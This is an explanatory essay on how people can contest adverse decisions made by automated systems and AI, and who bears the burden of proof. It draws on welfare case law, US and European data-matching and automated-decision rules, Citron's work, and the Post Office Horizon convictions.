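# Contestability and the burden of proof when automated systems and AI make adverse decisions about people

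## What contesting a decision involves and who must prove what

Public agencies and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, who must repay money, who is suspected of fraud and whose account is closed. An adverse decision is one that takes something from a person or refuses them something. Contestability is the person's practical ability to find out about such a decision, challenge its grounds and have it corrected. It depends heavily on the burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed fact, because whoever bears that burden loses if the fact stays unproved. In several large failures, people had to disprove claims that the authorities had never properly shown to be true. These were the Post Office prosecutions in Britain, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme.

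### One disputed phone call

One small British case illustrates most of the vocabulary. A council miscalculated a woman's income, paid her too much housing benefit, and wanted the money back. Under the regulations, it could recover the overpayment unless an official error had caused it and she could not reasonably have realised that she was getting too much. She had suspected a mistake, but she told the appeal tribunal that she had phoned the council to report it and that an officer had assured her the award was correct. The council had no record of any call. She lost, but on a further appeal Social Security Commissioner Edward Jacobs sent the case back for a complete rehearing (*CH/4065/2001*, 2002).

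Jacobs put the legal burden, meaning the full burden of proof, on the state, which had to show that it could recover the money. The woman bore at least an evidential burden, the narrower duty to produce enough evidence to put a point in dispute. She had only her own word, and Jacobs wrote that supporting evidence would help but was not strictly necessary. The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be, was the balance of probabilities, so the question was whether she more likely than not made the call. American lawyers similarly divide the burden into a burden of persuasion and a burden of production, as Brodoff, a former chief administrative law judge, explains in *Lifting Burdens* (2008), a critique of American welfare hearings.

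Courts need these rules because they do not leave disputed facts open. "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened," Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords. If the party with the burden fails to prove that something happened, the court treats it as not having happened. A tribunal that could not decide about the phone call would have to ask which party had to prove it.

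A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as established until the other side produces evidence against it. The council came close to asking for one when it replied that its staff recorded every call and that it knew of no lapses. If the tribunal had presumed that the log was complete, the woman would have had to find a fault in a recording system she had never seen. Jacobs rejected that approach because a missing record could settle the matter only if the system were infallible, and Jacobs doubted that any manual system was. The tribunal therefore had to look into how staff logged calls and how likely a mistake was.

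A default rule also determines what happens when a person does not reply or evidence is missing. If the woman had never appealed, the council's decision would have stood and nobody would have asked about the log.

### Contesting a decision and seeking recourse

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what to change before applying again. The technical literature calls this recourse, which is different from contesting whether the refusal was right. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, because the applicant accepts the decision as sound and wants to know how to get a different one. Contesting concerns a past decision and is adversarial, since the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error. The usual tool for recourse is the counterfactual explanation, such as "the bank would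 have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". This is useful to an applicant who does earn too little, but much less so if the bank has recorded the applicant's income wrongly.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, formally distinguish normatively contestable decisions from epistemically contestable ones. Let *y* be the fact that the decision maker cares about but cannot observe, with *y* = 1 if, for example, a student cheated in an exam and *y* = 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is *y*, which means penalising the students who cheated and nobody else. Since the school cannot see *y*, it relies on features *x*, such as the submitted answers. The epistemically correct decision is 1 if *p*(*x*), the probability of cheating given those features, is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The school's actual decision rests on an estimate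 of *p* and on the features it has on file, and either may be wrong. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the true probability and the true features warrant.

An accusation can be justified by the evidence and still be false. For example, an honest student may hand in work with every statistical mark of cheating. By choosing a threshold, the school has accepted that this will sometimes happen.

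Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision by the decision maker's own standards. The first is a wrong feature value. If the model is sound and the corrected value would change the result, the decision maker can uphold the decision only by doubting its own model. The second is overruling evidence, which is relevant information the system never considered, such as the student's drafts and version history or the phone call in the housing benefit case. The third is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 equally good models, and 30 of them would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would reject. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a randomly chosen model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

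Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that counterfactuals and similar explanations can show only that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote view counterfactuals somewhat more favorably, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks because they set a lower standard. They ask only for evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Their best examples also concern discrimination, as when a rejected applicant would have got the interview had he been white, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside and ask what would justify a reversal. The difference between triggering a review and winning it is close to the legal distinction between an evidential burden and a legal burden.

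The formal account assumes that the decision maker wants the right answer and will give way to good evidence. It acknowledges that this is not true of many real disputes, and leaves open who would then have to supply the evidence.

### What a challenge needs

Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), describe a model procedure drawn from earlier research: a decision, notice of the decision, notice that the person may contest it, an explanation, a channel for the challenge, and a review. In real cases, a challenge can fail at each of these steps or after the review.

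To contest a decision, a person has to know that it was made and on what grounds. For government systems, *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends a notice that discloses the use of automation and gives enough detail for people to know what they must present in reply. A notice that gives the wrong grounds can be as bad as one that gives none. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a House of Lords case, a man in Northern Ireland who lived on benefits took responsibility for his estranged brother's funeral and claimed a payment towards it. The department refused, saying that a closer relative should have paid. The only closer relative was the father, whom the rules expressly exempted because he was a hospital in-patient, so anyone who answered the stated ground would have been arguing about the wrong issue.

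The next step is to examine the evidence. In *McCarthy v. Apfel* (2000), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the Social Security Administration demanded repayment of $10,207 in overpaid disability benefits. The only document in the record that listed the payments was the agency's own letter demanding the money, and the court held that the letter could not prove the amount. The government held better proof in its computerised payment records and cancelled Treasury cheques. Where software made the decision, Landau and colleagues say the agency must also be able to run the same inputs again and get the same output, which means keeping track of every version of the system.

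The person must also reach someone who can change the result, and most people try this without help. Figures Brodoff obtained from Washington State's hearings office show that, in the year to June 2006, lawyers appeared for 112 of the 11,722 people who requested a hearing. Of the 1,736 who got one, 286 were represented.

Errors must also be corrected in time. The US Supreme Court's *Lavine v. Milne* (1976) concerned a New York rule that barred people from welfare for 75 days if they had quit a job in order to claim it. Officials could take 90 days to decide an appeal. The Court saw no constitutional defect in this, partly because the state appeared to owe back payments to anyone who won. But the benefit was about $3.10 a day plus a shelter allowance, and people who need that money cannot easily wait three months for it. Abiri, in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), calls for published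 timelines and for remedies that fix the rule as well as the individual outcome, so that the next person does not have to contest the same problem from the beginning.

### How the burden moves

A legal rule can explicitly place the burden of proof on the person affected. Under the New York statute, officials "deemed" anyone who applied for welfare within 75 days of leaving a job to have left it to get welfare, unless the applicant supplied evidence to the contrary. The US Supreme Court denied that this shifted the burden, since applicants must also prove every other condition of eligibility. It acknowledged that who bears the burden may decide the case, but held that outside criminal law this is normally not a constitutional issue.

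Legal rules also split the burden of proof within a single dispute. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency must prove that an overpayment occurred and how much it was, while the recipient must prove that he was not at fault. In Britain, the Social Security Commissioner's decision *CSIS/355/2004* required the department to prove the overpayment and the claimant to prove anything she wanted to set off against it.

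The burden of proof can also shift less visibly, when a person does not respond. As the Ninth Circuit described the practice, the Social Security Administration decides on its own that it has overpaid someone, sends a notice, and leaves it to the recipient to ask for reconsideration or a waiver. The agency formally carries the burden of proof, but it never has to meet that burden if the recipient does not reply. Replying is also risky, because the lower court had treated McCarthy's partial repayments and his request for a waiver as a tacit admission that he had received the money.

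In *Kerr* the House of Lords treated silence more evenly, allowing an adverse inference against a claimant who withholds information he could reasonably supply and also against a department that fails to look up information it could find. The funeral payment depended partly on whether the dead man's other siblings were on benefits, and the claimant had not spoken to them for twenty years. The department could have searched its files using a name and a date of birth, but it never asked him for the dates. Baroness Hale held that the department could not use its failure to ask to defeat the claim. She added that the rule about siblings was an exception to entitlement and not a condition of it, so the department had to bear "the burden of the collective ignorance" in any case.

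Missing records can shift the burden of proof in practice even when the law has not changed. In *RP v Secretary of State (SPC)* (2015), the state sought to recover £23,135 from a pensioner, going back to July 2004, the earliest date for which it still had records. He testified that he had phoned before then to report his occupational pension. The first tribunal believed him but upheld most of the debt because it was not satisfied that he had called the right office. Yet the state had to prove every fact that justified recovery. On a second appeal, the Upper Tribunal sent the case back because the first tribunal had not adequately explained why the call had probably gone to the wrong office.

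This drift is stronger with opaque software because, as Huang and Grote note, the affected person has to detect the error. Hirsbrunner and colleagues would put the burden on the operator of the AI system instead. Brodoff would give the state both burdens in welfare hearings, and a higher standard of proof, "clear and convincing evidence", because the agency has the information and the appellant may go hungry. A fair objection is that some facts, such as why a person left a job, are best known to that person. The approach in *Kerr*, which depends on who could have found out a fact, handles such cases better than a blanket reversal would. Brodoff's rule also applies only at a hearing, so it doesn't help people who never ask for one.

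### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. An agency compares two databases and flags 1,000 people as ineligible for the payments they receive, although 600 of them are eligible. It writes to all 1,000 and stops the payments of those who do not answer. If 30% of the eligible people do not answer, 180 wrongly lose their payments, even if every eligible person who replies keeps theirs.

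Now suppose that the agency searches its own records before it writes to anyone, and that the search clears 90% of the eligible people. That leaves 60 eligible people to write to, and if 30% of them don't reply, 18 lose wrongly. The search also wrongly clears 5% of the 400 ineligible people, which is 20 people.

| | Silence counts as guilt | The agency checks its records first |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who must answer a letter | 600 | 60 |
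| Eligible people who lose payments | 180 | 18 |
| Ineligible people cleared by the check | 0 | 20 |

The match is equally inaccurate in both versions, but the check changes who loses money because of its errors. Without the check, the losses fall on the eligible people least able to deal with a letter. With it, the public pays for 1,000 searches and 20 undeserved benefits, and 162 fewer people lose money they were entitled to. If wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly continuing one count as equally harmful, the search would do more harm than good only if it cleared more than 40% of the ineligible people.

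Treating people who don't respond as ineligible also makes the match look more accurate than it is. If none of the 400 ineligible people clears himself, the agency will record 580 confirmed cases instead of 400, because it will include the 180 eligible people who didn't respond. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Lavine* that New York had "no incentive to deny benefits wrongfully", since each successful appeal costs the state money. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 180, because they never appeal.

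The flags could come from different kinds of systems. Systems based on fixed rules or data matching apply a formula or compare entries in two databases, so a person may be able to trace an error to a particular record or rule. A statistical risk score estimates a probability. As Landau and colleagues point out, a probabilistic tool gets some share of cases wrong even when it is built and used correctly, so proof that it was working properly does little to show that it was right about a particular person. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email, and a person may need to contest something it read or did along the way as well as the result.

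## What the law already required before the failures, 1970 to 2008

The main safeguards are older than the computer systems that went wrong. By 1980 American courts required agencies to give notice and reasons before they cut off a benefit, and French law let people contest the reasoning of a computer system that officials used against them. In 1988 the US Congress barred federal agencies from acting on an unchecked data match. But each rule applied only in its own jurisdiction, and most left it to the person affected to start a challenge.

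### A hearing before payments stop

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who thought a welfare recipient no longer qualified had to discuss it with the recipient first. A supervisor then sent the recipient a letter of reasons, and she had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped immediately. She could get a full hearing before an independent officer only after the payments had stopped, with back payment if she won. Twenty recipients sued, and they won in the US Supreme Court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

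Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, listed what the city had to do before it stopped a recipient's payments. It had to give her timely notice with detailed reasons, and let her speak to the decision maker in person and question the witnesses against her. She could bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to supply one. The decision maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. Brennan did not require a full trial or formal findings of fact.

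A hearing after payments stopped came too late because a welfare recipient had nothing else to live on. If the city stopped her payments by mistake, she had to look for food and rent money while she waited, which made it harder to pursue an appeal. The rules required a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but the Court recorded a concession at oral argument that officials did not meet these limits.

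New York replied that it would have to keep paying ineligible people until their hearings and would rarely get the money back. It added that most people did not challenge a termination, so holding hearings afterwards saved effort. Brennan thought prompt hearings could limit the cost. Justice Hugo Black dissented, and Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly* quotes his complaint that the ruling would "paralyze the government's efforts to protect itself" against wrongful claims.

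*Goldberg* does little for people who stay silent, because the city had to hold a hearing only for those who wanted one. Brennan's list of safeguards included no rule on who bore the burden of proof, but he did require the government to show the person the evidence behind its case so that she could try to prove it untrue. An agency can hardly meet that requirement if it cannot explain its software's output.

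### Weighing a hearing against its cost

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he told the state agency that his condition had not improved. The agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the conclusion by letter, and his benefits stopped that summer. Eldridge argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before they stopped. The Supreme Court rejected his argument six to two in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion set out a test that American courts still use.

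A court applying the test considers the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards. It weighs these against the government's interest, including the money and staff time that extra safeguards would require.

On the private interest, Powell reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a recipient may have savings or a working spouse, and can turn to welfare if he has neither. He accepted that the hardship could still be significant, since the whole appeal took more than a year. On the risk of error, he thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty.

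Organisations supporting Eldridge cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among appealed reconsideration decisions, while the other side cited an overall rate of 3.3%. The lower rate is calculated over all terminations, which in effect counts every termination that nobody appealed as correct. Powell considered such statistics relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

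In assessing the government's interest, Powell counted the cost of additional hearings and of paying ineligible people in the meantime, and warned that other claimants might ultimately bear it. He also gave "substantial weight" to administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair. Eldridge also bore the burden of proof, because the statute required a worker to keep showing through medical evidence that he was disabled. The agency did not have to prove that he had recovered. In dissent, Brennan noted indications that after the benefits stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

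To see how the test applies to an automated suspension, suppose software compares housing payments with wage records and would suspend 2,000 people who appear to earn too much. It is wrong about 400 of them, often because two people share a name. A proposed safeguard is to call the employer before each suspension. Each call costs $40 and delays the suspension by a week, and the calls catch 300 of the 400 errors. The calls cost $80,000 in total. During that week the agency also pays $100 to each of the 1,600 ineligible people, or $160,000 in all. The safeguard costs $800 for each wrongful suspension it prevents. The agency would eventually repay those people without it, so a court has to decide whether sparing someone months without rent money is worth $800.

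If the software is wrong about only 40 people and the calls catch 30 of those errors, the same arithmetic gives $9,200. The outcome depends heavily on the error rate, which usually only the agency can measure. If the agency has not measured it, deferring to its good-faith judgment means the person who wants the safeguard must show that the system is unreliable.

Critics of the test can argue that it favors cheap, fast processing. Automation makes a suspension nearly free, while a hearing costs as much as before. An agency that automates can also issue far more suspensions, then cite the number of hearings they would require as a reason not to hold them. Powell made it easier for agencies to do this when he judged procedures by how they work in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

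Defenders can reply that Powell did not treat cost alone as decisive, and that computers also make some safeguards cheaper. An agency can search its own files automatically or print the disputed wage record in the notice. A software error recurs, so finding it once may protect thousands of people. This reply works better for notice and disclosure than for oral hearings, which still take an official's time.

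The facts of *Mathews* also limit how far an agency can rely on it. Before Eldridge's benefits stopped, the agency told him its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and the procedure gave him a summary of the evidence, access to his file and time to respond. The Court allowed the government to postpone the hearing until after benefits stopped, but it did not approve suspending payments without first explaining why.

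### The American law on data matching

Congress wrote more specific duties into the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. The Act covers computerised comparisons of federal records about people with other records, when the purpose is to check eligibility for a federal benefit or to recover money. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before sharing records, the agencies sign an agreement that states the purpose, the expected savings, the data to compare, the method of verifying results and what they know about the accuracy of the records. A Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials in the agency, has to approve it.
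2. After a match, the agency independently verifies the information before it stops, reduces or refuses a payment. Where relevant, it confirms how much income or property was involved, whether the person could actually use it, and during which periods.
3. The agency sends the person its findings and explains that she can contest them.
4. The agency waits for her response before acting.

Independent verification matters most for people who never reply, since the agency still has to establish the facts itself.

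Congress later loosened two of these duties. In 1988 the law required "an officer or employee" to verify the match and the agency to wait at least 30 days. The current text, which the US Department of Justice reprints, requires only that "the agency" verify it, so it no longer expressly requires a human check. The 30-day wait now applies only if the benefit program has no response period of its own, so a program that gives people ten days to respond can act after ten. A Data Integrity Board can also waive verification if the data show only a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid that person, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate.

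An agency can act before the notice period ends if waiting might endanger public health or safety. The Act also excludes many tax matches, statistical research, security clearances and certain law-enforcement investigations of named people. A risk score that an agency calculates from a single database is not a match, and a state that compares only its own records falls outside the Act. Enforcement is weak because a person can recover damages only if they show that the agency broke the law intentionally or willfully.

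The Act remains in force. The US Department of the Treasury's *CMPPA Annual Report 2025* lists 62 approvals by the department's board of new, renewed or re-established agreements, no refusals and no alleged violations. These figures indicate that the paperwork is in order but don't measure how carefully anyone verified individual matches.

In March 2025, two executive orders told federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing data and to make greater use of Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that checks payees against databases such as death records. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025), by White House budget director Russell Vought, then set the terms on which agencies could skip the formal matching agreement. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) waived the agreements under those terms from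 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029.

Under the waiver, agencies must still verify matches, notify people and let them contest the findings. They also sign a simpler data-sharing agreement, but Vought's list of its required contents leaves out several items that Congress required in 1988, including the estimate of savings and the information about the records' accuracy.

The number of records screened rose from 641 million in fiscal year 2025 to more than 2.3 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to Treasury figures in Newsroom America's *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* notes that a match does not automatically stop a payment and does not necessarily mean that the person is ineligible. Verifying matches therefore becomes more important as the number of checks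 grows.

A pending bill could narrow that duty. The *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act* (2026) passed the US House of Representatives in June and was on the Senate's floor list for 3 December, according to Newsroom America's *Senate Floor Today* (2026). Under the House version, some Treasury checks would no longer count as matching programs. To be exempt, a check could return only a yes-or-no answer and contain at most 20 record requests at a time, and the agency could not keep the resulting data for more than 30 days.

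The 1988 verification rule applies only to matching programs, so it probably would not cover such checks. The bill would forbid officials to take adverse action based solely on a match, but it would require them to verify eligibility further only "when necessary or appropriate or when required by applicable law". This would give the agency more discretion than the present rule does.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

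European law began from a different worry, that officials would let a computer judge a person's character. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link official files through a single identity number. The outcry led to France's data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of his personality, and barred public bodies and companies from basing such a decision on a profile alone. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

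The European Union adopted a version of the French rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 12 added a right to know the logic behind such decisions. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a human decision maker may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective.

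The word "solely" let an agency avoid Article 15 by having an official approve each result, even though the Commission was worried about officials trusting the computer too much. The article also covered only decisions that evaluated personal aspects, so it might not have applied to a simple error in calculating a debt. Governments could also authorise automated decisions by law if they protected people's legitimate interests, for instance by letting them give their point of view.

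National laws could weaken the right further. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, a person who wanted to prevent solely automated decisions generally had to tell the organisation in writing. If she had not, the organisation had to inform her of such a decision, and she then had 21 days to ask it to reconsider. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive's rule in 2018.

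### Citron's warning about code

In "Technological Due Process" (2008), law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation undermined a basic division in American administrative law between making rules and applying them to individuals. When an agency makes a general rule, it usually has to publish a draft and take public comments. When it applies the rule to one person, it owes that person notice and a hearing. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code in effect makes a new rule without public comment, and the software then applies it to thousands of people who may never learn that the rule exists.

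Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. A hearing may not uncover such an error, because the notice seldom identifies the faulty rule and the hearing officer may assume that the computer is right.

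Citron also thought that the *Mathews* test worked badly for software. Suppose that examining a program costs $50,000 and a claimant has lost $200. The expense looks absurd for her case alone, but if the same fault has cost 5,000 people $200 each, the examination costs $10 per person and could recover $1 million. A court that weighs one claimant's loss against the whole cost will refuse the examination.

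She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. She also recommended that agencies train those officers to recognise automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over contrary evidence. Agencies should also, she argued, publish their source code, test it on sample cases, and not automate decisions that require discretion. The audit trail and the explanation mainly help people who appeal, while testing before release would also protect people who don't appeal.

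Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme later confirmed much of her diagnosis. Michigan's software issued fraud findings with little or no human involvement, and Robodebt applied an income-averaging formula that had no proper legal basis. The Post Office prosecutions support her narrower point about trust in computers, since courts convicted people based on faulty accounting records. The Dutch scandal fits less well, because officials and judges caused much of the damage by reading the law harshly, and correct code would have done the same damage.

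## The presumption that computers are reliable and the Post Office convictions, 1984 to 2026

Before 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had worked properly. Courts then began to presume that it had, and they were still doing so when Citron warned in 2008 about misplaced trust in computers. The law changed just as the Post Office was installing Horizon, the accounting system whose figures it used to convict hundreds of the people who ran its branches.

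### Section 69 and its repeal

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer-produced document into evidence only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant times, or that any malfunction could not have affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the wording.

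Courts did not demand much proof that a computer was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that the prosecution did not need a computer expert. It accepted the testimony of a store detective who knew how the tills worked and said that the system had given no trouble.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section missed the main source of error, because most computer mistakes are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. It also argued that systems had become too complicated for anyone to certify in full, and that a party who had only received a printout might know nothing about the computer that produced it. The Commission considered the rule inconsistent because it covered a printout that a party put before the court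 but not one that an expert had used in forming an opinion.

The Post Office had wanted the change. According to Law Gazette, it complained that a prosecution might fail simply because the evidence did not meet the rule's "technical requirements". Horizon's faults later undermined the Commission's claim about obvious errors, because they produced shortfalls that looked exactly like missing cash.

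Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from April 2000, and enacted nothing in its place. Courts returned to the common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. In theory, the defendant carries only an evidential burden, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

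### From a shortfall to a conviction

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local branches for the Post Office. Horizon, software that Fujitsu built and maintained, used the recorded transactions to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall, but the shortfall alone could not show whether the cause was theft, a miscount, a typing mistake or a software fault.

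The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. The Post Office treated this as liability for every shortfall. Subpostmasters had to accept Horizon's figure at the end of each accounting period to keep trading. Those who could not pay sometimes declared cash that wasn't there, which was itself a crime, false accounting.

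Signing the accounts could also shift the burden of proof in a civil claim. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, a High Court judge held in 2007 that Castleton had to show the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, and went bankrupt owing about £26,000 plus £321,000 in legal costs.

Seema Misra's prosecution shows how the presumption worked in a criminal court. She ran the Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where auditors in January 2008 found £74,609 less than Horizon's records showed she should have. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and a jury at Guildford Crown Court tried her for theft in October 2010. The prosecution had no direct evidence that she had taken any money. It argued that the money was missing, that Horizon was robust, and that she would have noticed if the computer had gone wrong.

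To answer that, Misra needed to show what might have gone wrong inside the system. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and records of the faults its engineers had investigated, but she had no access of her own to either. Her lawyers applied repeatedly for more disclosure, and judges refused. Her expert could suggest faults but could not show that any had affected her branch. The jury heard about one known bug, at a branch in Falkirk, but a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, testified that it had not affected hers. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months.

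Three days before the trial opened, a Post Office lawyer received a report of another bug, which had affected about 60 branches. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon that Misra had never used, so it could not have caused her shortfall. But the report contradicted the claim that the system was robust, and the defence never saw it.

Under the presumption, defendants needed evidence of a fault before a court would question the computer, but they could get the records containing that evidence only by persuading a court to question the computer. The barrister Paul Marshall, who later acted for subpostmasters, said that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could do was point to the shortfalls, Computer Weekly reports. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that they were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, and calls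 the task of rebutting the presumption "bordering on oppressive", especially in private prosecutions. In these cases, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

A reliable system can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that 12,000 branches each complete 12 accounts a year, and that a software fault creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 accounts. That gives 72 false shortfalls among 144,000 accounts. If theft causes another 48, the software causes 60% of the 120 shortfalls, even though it gets 99.95% of the accounts right. Evidence that Horizon usually worked therefore did little to show whether a particular subpostmaster was a thief, and the prosecution needed evidence about that branch and that shortfall.

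Many defendants never tested Horizon's figures at trial. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge if she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon.

### The judgments, the statute and the inquiry

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil action against the Post Office. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that, under their contract, subpostmasters were not liable for a shortfall that was not a real loss, and that signing the accounts did not bind them to a figure they had disputed. The ruling removed the basis on which Castleton had lost his case.

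Fraser's second judgment, in December 2019, dealt with Horizon itself. He found that the original system, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had serious faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust. With both earlier versions, there was a material risk that the software had caused a shortfall in a branch's accounts. Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

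These findings came from records that individual defendants had lacked. The claimants' expert studied thousands of entries in Fujitsu's error log and fault reports, though the Post Office had at first resisted handing over the log. The 555 claimants had outside funding for that dispute, which someone defending a single prosecution could not have afforded.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. The court upheld the other three convictions because the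 prosecution's case in each did not depend on Horizon's figures.

By January 2024, when a television drama made the scandal a national political issue, courts had overturned only about 100 of more than 900 convictions on appeal. Some of those convicted had died, others wanted nothing more to do with the courts, and in many cases the papers no longer existed. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the remaining convictions that met its conditions, with no need for an appeal. The Act covered offences such as theft and false accounting in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law.

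The Act reversed the default, so that a person who did nothing was cleared instead of remaining convicted. Critics objected that Parliament was overriding the courts, and that the Act would clear some people who really had stolen. The government accepted that risk because checking each case would have taken years. It asked people claiming compensation under the Act to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence.

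The Act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. It also left out two other groups, one of which is the people whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted. There are about 100 of them, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026), and the department had still not finished reviewing their cases in July 2026.

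The other group is people convicted over Capture, an accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for them, put their number at fewer than 30 in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The government has agreed to compensate them, but the Post Office opposed the first of their appeals. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that it was still under pressure to drop its objections in June 2026. Even people who won sometimes waited decades. In February 2026 Beamish told the Lords that a Northumberland postmistress prosecuted in 1998 had received the letter overturning her conviction only that month, as Parallel Parliament records.

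A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. Williams estimated that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom had been convicted on Horizon evidence and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams found that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He made 19 recommendations, including free legal advice for people deciding whether to accept a compensation offer. Many of them were again negotiating with the Post Office on their own.

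### Three ways to change the rule

One option is to restore a duty to prove reliability. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69, as Parallel Parliament records. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported it, citing AI and deepfakes as well as Horizon. Such a duty puts the burden of proof on the party most likely to hold the records. But the old section 69 was easy to satisfy. A Post Office manager could probably have met it by testifying, as the store detective did in *Shephard*, that Horizon had given no trouble. Section 69 was also in force during the Capture prosecutions of the 1990s, so if those convictions were unsafe, it failed to prevent them.

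Chakrabarti's revised version in March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament reprints the text, which also called for court rules giving people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. These conditions would spare courts a dispute over every text message, but they are weak where nobody challenges the evidence. A defendant who pleads guilty under pressure, as Hamilton did, challenges nothing, so the prosecution would still not have to prove that the system worked.

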